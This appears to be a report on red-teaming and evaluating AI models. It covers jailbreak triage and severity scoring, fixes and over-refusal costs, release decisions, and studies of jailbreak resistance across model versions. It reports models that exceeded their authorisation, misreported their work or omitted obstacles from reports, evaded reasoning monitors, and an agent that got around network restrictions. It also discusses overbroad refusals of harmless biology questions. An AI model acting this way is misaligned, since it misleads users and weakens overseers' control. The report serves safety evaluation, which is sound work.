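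Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can establish. They consider the first the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole company instead of a single model. The fourth level would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

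They also recommend that audit findings lapse when the conditions they were based on change, which can happen within days or weeks. This is a demanding standard for the accord's new auditors, because one that starts work in January 2027 and reports a few months later may be describing safeguards that the company has already replaced, unless its contract gives it access to each new version.

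## From findings to fixes and a release decision

After the tests, a developer has a list of findings and usually a launch date. It has to decide which findings to fix first, how to fix them, and whether it can accept what remains. When security teams sort findings by urgency, they call it triage.

One well-documented finding, reported by Amazon researchers, led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Because the US government was involved, Anthropic had to explain publicly how it handled the problem.

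### Reproducing and grading the finding

A triage team first has to reproduce the finding, because a submitted output may not have come from the model. In the Amazon case the behaviour was real, so the next question was how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic gave the tasks in the report to weaker models, and they could do them too. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit demonstration.

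At the time, AI developers had no agreed scale for grading such a result. Ordinary software flaws have one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic has since published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
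| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to use it | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The team adds up the scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find and use.

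Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the team can raise but not lower. The team might raise the level if no quick fix exists, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. It might also raise the level for a single dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because a narrow and unreliable jailbreak that exposed such a flaw could still have a low total.

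Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would receive a high grade. The same jailbreak would be graded CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this reasoning the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could do everything the report described. Yet it led to a suspension of almost three weeks. An agreed scale might not have prevented the government's order, but it would have given the two sides something more specific to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed.

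One weakness of the scale is that its baseline includes other companies' public models, so a jailbreak gets a lower severity score whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards. This baseline makes sense for a developer estimating how much harm its own fix would prevent, but if every developer uses it, each can leave a shared vulnerability in place because the others have it too. The score also depends on how thoroughly someone has tested the technique. A jailbreak that its discoverer tried only on easy targets may work on difficult ones, so the triage team should try those before settling on a low score.

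Anthropic now uses the scale in its release documents. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That finding does not rule out jailbreaks rated high. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because "universal" describes only breadth, one of the scale's four axes.

### Finding the layer and testing the repair

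A team can often find the safeguard that failed by switching off one safeguard at a time and repeating the attack. In the Amazon case, the classifiers around the model failed. Anthropic sets these to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly disguised harmful request still looks suspicious enough to block. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique got past the classifiers but gave access only to routine defensive work inside this margin.

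Anthropic fixed this with a new classifier that blocks the reported attack more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover the other attacks a determined attacker would try. The US testing body CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic didn't describe CAISI's attacks or say how often they succeeded.

The last step is to record the problems that remain after the fix. Anthropic disclosed that the model may still occasionally answer, though without enough detail to help an attacker, and that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests. A useful internal record would also include the exact configuration, the number of attempts behind the percentage, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

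### Choosing a fix

A new classifier was one of several options. The speeds in this table are rough, and a developer can combine the fixes.

| Fix | Speed | Main costs | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on attacks | Weeks, or the next version | Computing, training data and new tests of the whole model | Other behaviour may change |
| New classifier | Days to weeks | Training data and an extra check on requests | Blocks more harmless requests |
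| Changed refusal boundary | Fast if the model has an adjustable setting, otherwise as slow as training | Repeat tests on both sides of the line | Less help with legitimate work near the line |
| Restricted access | Almost immediate | Vetting users, lost sales | Honest users lose access, and the flaw remains for everyone else |
| Delay | Immediate | Lost sales, and time for competitors to catch up | Users keep the old model and its faults |

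OpenAI used most of these measures on GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it paused some work on the model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still failed to refuse about one request in 12, which is one reason to keep filters around it.

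OpenAI then limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that safeguards could mistakenly flag legitimate work. OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high risk. This is a sensible way to limit the side effects, as long as the company identifies the right accounts.

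The fix has to match the fault. If the restaurant chain's assistant pays forbidden refunds only when a customer uses a particular trick, a filter may be enough. If it tells honest customers that it has sent refunds when it hasn't, neither a filter for malicious messages nor vetting customers will help. The chain would have to retrain the assistant or check every claim it makes against the payment records.

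### Why training on known attacks can fix only those attacks

Suppose testers find that the assistant pays a forbidden refund when a customer writes that "the manager already approved it". The developer collects 500 variations of this message and trains the assistant to refuse them all. Training reinforces any change that produces the right answer on those messages, so the assistant might learn to check approvals, or it might learn to refuse requests that contain the word "manager".

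In the second case, the old attacks all fail, so the problem looks solved even though a fraudster who claims approval from head office still gets the money. The fix also creates an over-refusal, because an honest customer whose refund a manager did approve gets nothing.

Three tests would show what the assistant has learned. Replaying the 500 messages shows whether the training took effect. Testing variations kept out of training shows whether the effect extends to new wordings of the same idea. Then a tester who knows about the repair should search for a way around it, as a fraudster would. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in the first test, 10% in the second and 45% in the third, the developer should report all three rates.

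OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests of GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier rounds, followed by new searches with its latest automated attackers. The value of a new search depends on how good the attacker is, but it is still much better evidence than rerunning old attacks. The sharp drop in successful attacks on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models is therefore more convincing than Anthropic's 99% block rate, because OpenAI obtained it with attackers that could adapt to the target.

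### The price in over-refusal

A developer may give up a lot of harmless use for safety. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so people who asked about their lab results or biology homework often got the weaker fallback model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to release the model with a broad classifier. Company tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and harmful work in biology can look much like medical research. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In the meantime, people could use the model for everything the broad classifier didn't block.

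In August, Anthropic loosened the safeguards and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. It had first rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules and checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends.

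These were sensible checks, but the announcement gives a percentage only for the fallbacks, which doesn't show how many dangerous questions the new classifier misses. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 biology questions, 20 are dangerous. The old classifier blocks 9,000, including all 20, and the new one blocks 1,350, which is 85% fewer. Those 1,350 might include all 20 dangerous questions or only 12, and the reduction would be 85% either way. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous questions each classifier missed, both when people asked openly and when they tried to disguise the question.

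Anthropic lifted only some restrictions on Fable 5. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic planned to serve those researchers through vetted access.

A developer can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. A better model or classifier can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, whereas changing only the threshold for refusal usually reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

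### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new version was better at long tasks and less likely to stop before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls laziness. On 28 September, the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

Internal tests had found two main faults. The model sometimes exceeded its authority by continuing without the user's permission or using outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also misreported its work more often than GPT-6 Astra, including what it had and hadn't done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release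 next Astra model over safety worries*.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. Overstepping those limits is worse when the agent also gives a false account of what it did. The user can at least undo the damage if the agent reports it honestly, but otherwise may not know about it.

None of the usual quick fixes suited these faults. They could affect an honest user with an ordinary task, so blocking malicious requests or limiting access to trusted customers would not have removed them. Monitoring might have caught some of the unauthorised actions, but probably after the agent had started them.

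OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, but planned to investigate the causes of the problems and train later GPT-6 models from the same base. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, while Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* describes the release as scrapped, and both are partly right. OpenAI did release the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses as a point of comparison.

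Days before the decision, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. Mint reports that the agent ran on a different model, so the incident was not evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra, but it may have made OpenAI less willing to take a risk.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: released with changes

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's tests had also found the new version worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. It was less resistant to jailbreaks, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the system card passages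 that thezvi quotes.

OpenAI responded to the weaker jailbreak resistance by adjusting the boundary between the high-risk requests the model answers and those it refuses. If the new boundary makes the model refuse more, an attacker can no longer succeed just by making a dangerous request look borderline, but making it look completely harmless may still work. The adjustment therefore compensates for the lower resistance but doesn't necessarily restore it, and thezvi judged that it had only partly solved the problem.

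The company also restricted access to the more permissive cybersecurity settings, expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened containment for internal training and testing. Outside testers contributed to the fixes too. For example, SecureBio's DNA-screening tests led OpenAI to supply an updated version.

The difference between the two decisions is easier to understand for jailbreaks than for reporting. A jailbreak needs an attacker, and OpenAI had several ways to make an attack harder. But an agent that leaves a known obstacle out of its report can mislead any user, which is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much rarer or less serious. OpenAI could settle this by publishing results for both models on the same reporting test.

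A model doesn't automatically fail because it is worse than an earlier model in some way, and the result can depend on which earlier model the developer compares it with. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September after finding it slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. A developer that wants its decisions to be predictable should choose which model to compare against, and the largest decline it will accept, before it sees the results.

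### Who can stop a release

OpenAI made the decision in both cases. Its Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level requires. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. This raised the requirements for release but did not prevent it, and OpenAI released the model the next month with stronger safeguards. OpenAI also checks a new model before staff can use it, and a model that fails its alignment tests at that stage should not reach internal users.

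OpenAI's framework leaves enough room for judgement that careful readers could disagree about whether it allows a release. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI based this belief on indirect tests and expert opinion, including that of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work independently.

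Outside testers can influence the release decision but can't veto it. Anthropic says their input contributes to its risk assessments and launch decisions. The US government's position is less clear, because it had no formal power to approve a release but could effectively end one. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*. Weeks earlier, an export control order had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

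Outsiders mostly see the evidence that a developer puts in the system card, which the developer can change after release. OpenAI (2026) corrected some health results for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after launch because of a faulty test set-up, and also updated some of its alignment tests. It listed the changes with their dates, so readers can tell that some of the current figures are not the ones the company had when it decided to release the model.

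Outsiders have even less evidence about a model a developer holds back. OpenAI explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision in a statement to journalists, and the press coverage doesn't give failure rates or a pass mark, or name the person who made the final decision. A short report on the tests the model failed would let outsiders check whether those faults are fixed in later versions.

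## How resistance to attack changes from one version to the next

A new version of a model is not always harder to attack than the last, even when the developer has fixed weaknesses in each version. OpenAI, for example, found in its tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers report steady gains in resistance across versions and others report gains followed by losses, partly because they compare versions in different ways.

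### Replay and fresh attack

Testers can compare two versions of a model by replay or by fresh attack. In a replay, they send stored attacks, unchanged, to another version. In a fresh attack, they search for new ways to attack the version now under test. Suppose the restaurant chain's testers found 50 messages that got forbidden refunds from last year's assistant. In a replay, they send the same 50 messages to this year's assistant. In a fresh attack, they spend another two weeks trying to defraud the new assistant in any way they can.

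Replaying stored attacks on a new version takes little work, and the attacks don't vary with the testers' skill or mood. But replay can find only old weaknesses, and it biases the comparison in favour of the new version, because the testers stored only attacks that had worked on the old one. Suppose they send 1,000 messages, each with a 5% chance of success, and store the 50 or so that work. If they replay these on the same assistant, only two or three will work again. The success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 5%, though the assistant hasn't changed. To avoid this mistake, the testers should replay the stored attacks on the old version too and compare the two replays.

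A low success rate for replayed attacks can also have little to do with safety. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer to a second model if it works strongly on the first and the two models have similar internal representations of text. A retrained model may therefore resist an old attack only because it processes the wording differently, and a small rewording might make the attack work again.

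The success rate of replayed attacks also depends on which attacks researchers choose to replay. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers designed web pages to hijack one model and kept only those that worked in at least two of three runs. They then showed these pages to two models from other families. Depending on the defence and the type of agent, 80% to 97% of the pages also worked on the other models. The rate would probably have been lower if the researchers had also replayed the pages that failed.

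A fresh attack can find new weaknesses, but its result depends on the attacker, who may have improved since the last test. It also depends on luck, so two searches of the same model can give different success rates. The tester also has to limit the effort, because an unlimited search may succeed against every version, and the success rate then can't be used to tell which was hardest to break. For *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran an automated search until a judge model accepted an attack, and reached 100% success on all 36 models they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-nano. The number of queries might still distinguish the versions. On the five models for which they counted queries, the search needed a median of 24 per harmful request, and up to 5,589.

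### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the AI4I study, compares three Anthropic models under fresh attacks: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in order of release. Franco attacked each model with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using both tree search and one-shot persuasion, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. The same five-judge panel scored every attempt under its four-vote rule.

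| Share of attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods, successful | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search, successful | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, successful | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods, target replied | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, successful when the target replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, successful when the target replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

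The overall attack success rate roughly halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Under tree search, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 mostly because of the attempts it didn't reply to. When it did reply, it was about as easy to break. Some replies may be missing because Anthropic's classifiers blocked them. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, so part of the rise in replies with Fable 5.1 may have been deliberate.

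Among persuasion attempts that received a reply, the success rate rose almost fourteenfold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so missing replies can't explain the results. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message written without any feedback worked nearly as often as a full tree search.

The models also failed on different subjects. Attacks that asked for help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests for which someone can invent a plausible professional reason, such as psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5.1 improved on one of the most serious subjects, child safety, where tree search succeeded 5.5% of the time, down from 10.2% on Fable 5.

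The comparison has a serious confound, because Franco changed the attacker model between rounds. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that had its refusals removed. The attacks on Fable 5.1, some months later, used a similar version of Qwen3.8-27B, because the first attacker was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target were the same. The tree search on Fable 5.1 also used a different model to score attacks during the search.

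Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole increase. The new attacker should have helped about equally with both methods, but the increase was much larger for persuasion. It also shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer on anything, yet attacks on child safety succeeded about half as often. Finally, the two attackers are related and similar in size.

The second reason is fairly good evidence that the target itself changed. The first is weaker, because a persuasion attack consists of only one message and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can use feedback to improve a poor first draft. Two models of similar size may also differ in skill if one is newer. Attacking Fable 5 again with the new attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

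Anthropic's own tests offer some support for the direction of the change. In these tests, the model behind Fable 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor. Fable 5.1 therefore probably became easier to persuade, but the threefold increase in the overall rate is much less certain.

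### Four generations of Gemma

Google releases the weights of its Gemma models, so researchers can test several generations with the same attacker and judge. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compared four of them this way. For each model, a program evolved a varied archive of attacks on a grid of 288 cells, each combining a strategy, a text encoding and a kind of harm. Mitra ran this search three times per model, with different random seeds. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model found that the response was both harmful and not a refusal.

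| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Success of fresh attacks | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Fresh attacks on cybercrime | 70% | 47% | 83% | 2% |
| Fresh attacks on misinformation | 7% | 17% | 80% | 53% |

When Mitra instead replayed each archive against the other three generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks succeeded. These rates are low even allowing for the many archived attacks that had failed on their original target. Attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on that model and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4.

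New attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on any other generation, but attacks reused from Gemma 2 succeeded no more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, down from 19.0% on Gemma 2. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with the reused attacks would have wrongly concluded that it was much more resistant than Gemma 2.

Three searches per model are too few to show reliably which model is more resistant. The success rates ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% for Gemma 2 and from 32.9% to 35.2% for Gemma 3, so every result for Gemma 3 was higher than every result for Gemma 2. But six results can be split evenly between two models in 20 ways, and two of those give one model the three highest results. If the models were equally resistant, chance would therefore produce such a clean separation 10% of the time. Mitra calls the pattern directional for this reason and doesn't claim statistical significance.

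The results for undisguised requests also suggest that Gemma 3 is easier to attack than Gemma 2. Mitra sent 400 of these requests to each model, and about 45 succeeded on Gemma 3, compared with about 21 on Gemma 2. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. The reliability of the judge model is a bigger concern, because a larger judge model agreed with only 34 of the 46 verdicts of harm that Mitra checked.

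In the corrected results, attacks rarely kept much of their effectiveness from one model generation to the next. An earlier version of the paper had overstated how well attacks transferred by a factor of 6 to 16 because it counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. For instance, 44% to 46% of the attacks replayed on Gemma 3 avoided a refusal, but most of the responses were harmless. The correction did not change the ranking of the four models under fresh attack.

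Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images and resisted attacks best, so accepting images doesn't always make a model easier to attack. Mitra can't rule out that the cause was a change in training data or methods, or that a search for successful attacks finds more of them in a more capable model. Each generation in the study was also larger than the one before, so the effect of a new version is hard to separate from the effect of size.

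### Evidence of steady gains

OpenAI's models show the most impressive gains. For *GPT-Red*, the company tested each model from GPT-5.3 onwards with new prompt-injection attacks from its attacker model, using scenarios from the 2025 contest for human attackers. The attacks' success rate fell with every version and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from that contest on GPT-5.6, and none worked.

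Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's private reasoning rose even more, from 5.2% of the time for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on versions that GPT-Red had not trained against, which makes this test fairer than most replays. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

However, OpenAI measured much of this progress with the same attacker it had trained the models to resist. It has used attacks from GPT-Red's precursors in training since GPT-5.2. To check whether GPT-5.6 had learned to resist more than those particular attacks, the company trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested the model on one dataset from each area and all the agentic coding tasks, which it had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks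 in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. These results are evidence of general improvement, though a substantial share of the strongest attacks still worked.

In Gray Swan's outside tests, GPT-6 Astra also resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan and OpenAI both tested only prompt injection here, so their results don't show that resistance to jailbreaks improved as much.

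For jailbreaks, the evidence of steady gains comes mostly from replaying old attacks on newer models. Huang and colleagues, who built the JailMeter judge, tried 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that success generally fell in newer models, most clearly within a family. But when a method needed a model to practise on, they used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, so the newer models faced attacks tuned to older ones. The results show that old attacks work less well on newer models, but they don't show how those models would do against attacks tuned to them.

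0DIN reports a similar decline in how many of its catalogued jailbreaks worked. It counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 cut the last test short. The AI4I study also found Fable 5 more resistant than Opus 4.8. 0DIN's series ends with Fable 5, and Franco found a loss of resistance in the next version.

### Longer series of versions

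In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen. They checked whether the models resisted jailbreaks, whether altered wording made them misclassify a sentence, and whether they could pick the correct answer over a plausible invented one. They found that newer or larger models were not consistently more robust.

Version 1106 of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but did worst on the other two tests. On one sentiment test with unaltered text, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two. It often ignored the required answer format, which probably explains some of those errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems harmed its performance on other tasks, but outsiders can't check this. In the GPT-4o family, the newest version they tested resisted jailbreaks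 better than its predecessors but did not improve on misclassification.

They also tested GPT-3.5 every week under its general name, gpt-3.5-turbo. In mid-February 2024, accuracy fell on three of five classification tasks and rose on another. OpenAI had switched the name to a newer version on 16 February. If the restaurant chain had rented the model under that name, its assistant would have changed without the chain doing anything.

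These models are old, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current ones, but recent models show similar trade-offs. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly easier to manipulate with harmful standing instructions or by writing the start of its answer for it. It refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also refused harmless ones more often.

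For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI built jailbreaks by combining 67 simple techniques, without adapting them to any target. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. In an expert-designed set of 500 jailbreaks, ten were universal for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. On chemical, nuclear, explosives and hacking requests, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their test was too easy to show whether Fable 5 resists attack better than Opus 4.8.

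### Why the studies disagree

The type of attack probably explains more of the disagreement than any other factor. Resistance improved most clearly against prompt injection and replays of old jailbreaks, while the AI4I and Gemma studies searched for new jailbreaks. A new model can resist one kind of attack better than earlier models and another kind worse. The model behind Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, but it was the most resistant model Anthropic had tested on an outside benchmark for prompt injections hidden in third-party content.

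The mix of harms tested can also reverse a ranking. In the AI4I study, cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. For criminal and economic harms, the rates were 8.2% and 13.5%. A list of mainly hacking requests would therefore show a large improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, and a list of mainly fraud requests would show a decline, though each overall rate would be correct for its own list.

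Differences in judging explain less of the gap between models. When Mitra changed the judging criterion, success rates fell greatly, but the four Gemma models stayed in the same order. In the AI4I study, Fable 5 was the most resistant model however many votes a success required. Only the order of the other two changed, with Opus 4.8 looking slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough. A judge's strictness can therefore decide a close comparison, but it doesn't explain Fable 5's lead or Gemma 3's poor result.

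Some of the disagreement between studies comes from which versions they compare and how many tries they allow. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between how often models write working code and how often they write secure code. Comparing only the first and newest versions of the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models would suggest that the gap narrowed. With 50 tries per task, the gap widened in the middle versions before it narrowed, but this widening didn't appear with one try. Similarly, comparing only Gemma 1 with Gemma 4 would miss Gemma 3.

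Training a model against the attacks used in testing can make its resistance seem to improve more than it has. Timm and colleagues did not copy published jailbreaks word for word because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording, though the idea behind a jailbreak could still work in a new form. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that makes AI benchmarks, raises the possibility that developers will train models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak. The group may later test whether a model refuses because of the jailbreak's disguise or the harmful request it hides.

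Results from a less familiar set of attacks suggest that this is a real problem. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes stored attacks from a contest in which people hid instructions in emails. Researchers replayed them unchanged on models that had not been targets in the contest. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with at most 0.2% for attacks in standard tests for agents. They succeeded 32% of the time on SecAlign, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, compared with less than 5% for attacks in two standard tests. The contest attacks may have been stronger, but either way the standard tests had made both models look much safer than they were. Replay can therefore be a demanding test when the stored attacks are strong and the developer hasn't trained against them.

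## Choosing which tests to repeat on a new version

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks apart. A developer working at that pace can't repeat every test on every version, but a new version may be easier to attack than the last, so old results alone aren't enough. The developer has to decide which tests to rerun, which to replace, and when to redo the whole assessment.

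### What carries over, and how it wears out

A red-team campaign produces attacks, scenarios, attacker models, judges and severity grades. Testers can reuse all of these on the next version, but each becomes less useful over time.

Stored attacks are usually the first tests to become less useful, because developers train against them. Eventually a test saturates, meaning nearly every model passes and the scores no longer distinguish between models. When Anthropic tested five recent versions of Claude without a system prompt, all five gave harmless answers to at least 99.9% of single harmful requests about child safety. In longer conversations on the same subject, they behaved appropriately only 84% to 89% of the time. The single requests are still worth sending, since a sudden drop to 95% would be a serious warning, but only the longer conversations leave room to measure an improvement.

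Anthropic has retired a hacking benchmark called CyberGym because scores on it had saturated. It also plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that evades suppliers' screening, because the company doubts that a high score means the DNA would work.

Attacks can also leak into training data by accident, for example when a developer trains on web pages that quote a published test. Test writers can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove such pages. This doesn't help if someone copies the attacks without the marker.

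Scenarios stay useful longer than attacks because a tester can keep the setting and the goal and write a new attack for each version. OpenAI did this with the scenarios from the 2025 contest for human attackers, as *GPT-Red* describes.

A scenario becomes outdated when the product or its rules change. If the restaurant chain starts requiring staff approval for every refund, its old refund scenarios test a way of getting refunds that no longer exists. Something similar happened when the security firm Trajectory Labs attacked Claude Fable 5.1 with tasks it had already used on earlier models. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that its policy allowed one of them outright and that each individual request in the other ten was also allowed. In four of those ten, the testers still got a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. Whether the 11 count as successes depends on the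 policy in force, so a fair comparison with an earlier version has to judge both under the same policy.

A new version can look safe because the old attacker model used to test it is too weak. *GPT-Red* reports that on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 made about as much progress as the GPT-Red model on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones. When OpenAI trained an attacker without updating its defender, the attacker improved mainly against that defender and did worse against other models. A developer should therefore run its newest attacker on both the old version and the new one.

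Changes to the scoring or the test software can reverse a ranking. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test to support newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but someone who compared an old score with a new one could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. In another of Anthropic's tests, ExploitGym, each model judges whether its own exploits used the intended software flaw, so the judge changes with every version.

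Testers who change a test should also run it on the old versions, so that the results can be compared. Anthropic did this with its automated 400-turn hacking test. It removed two tasks that had stopped working, added seven and upgraded the model that checks for false successes. It then ran the new test eight times on each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as resistant as Fable 5. The result can't be compared with the 5.4% that Anthropic published for Fable 5 in June, because the tasks and the grader were different. A company that rents its model can't test old versions once the provider withdraws them, so it should run any new test on the old version before then.

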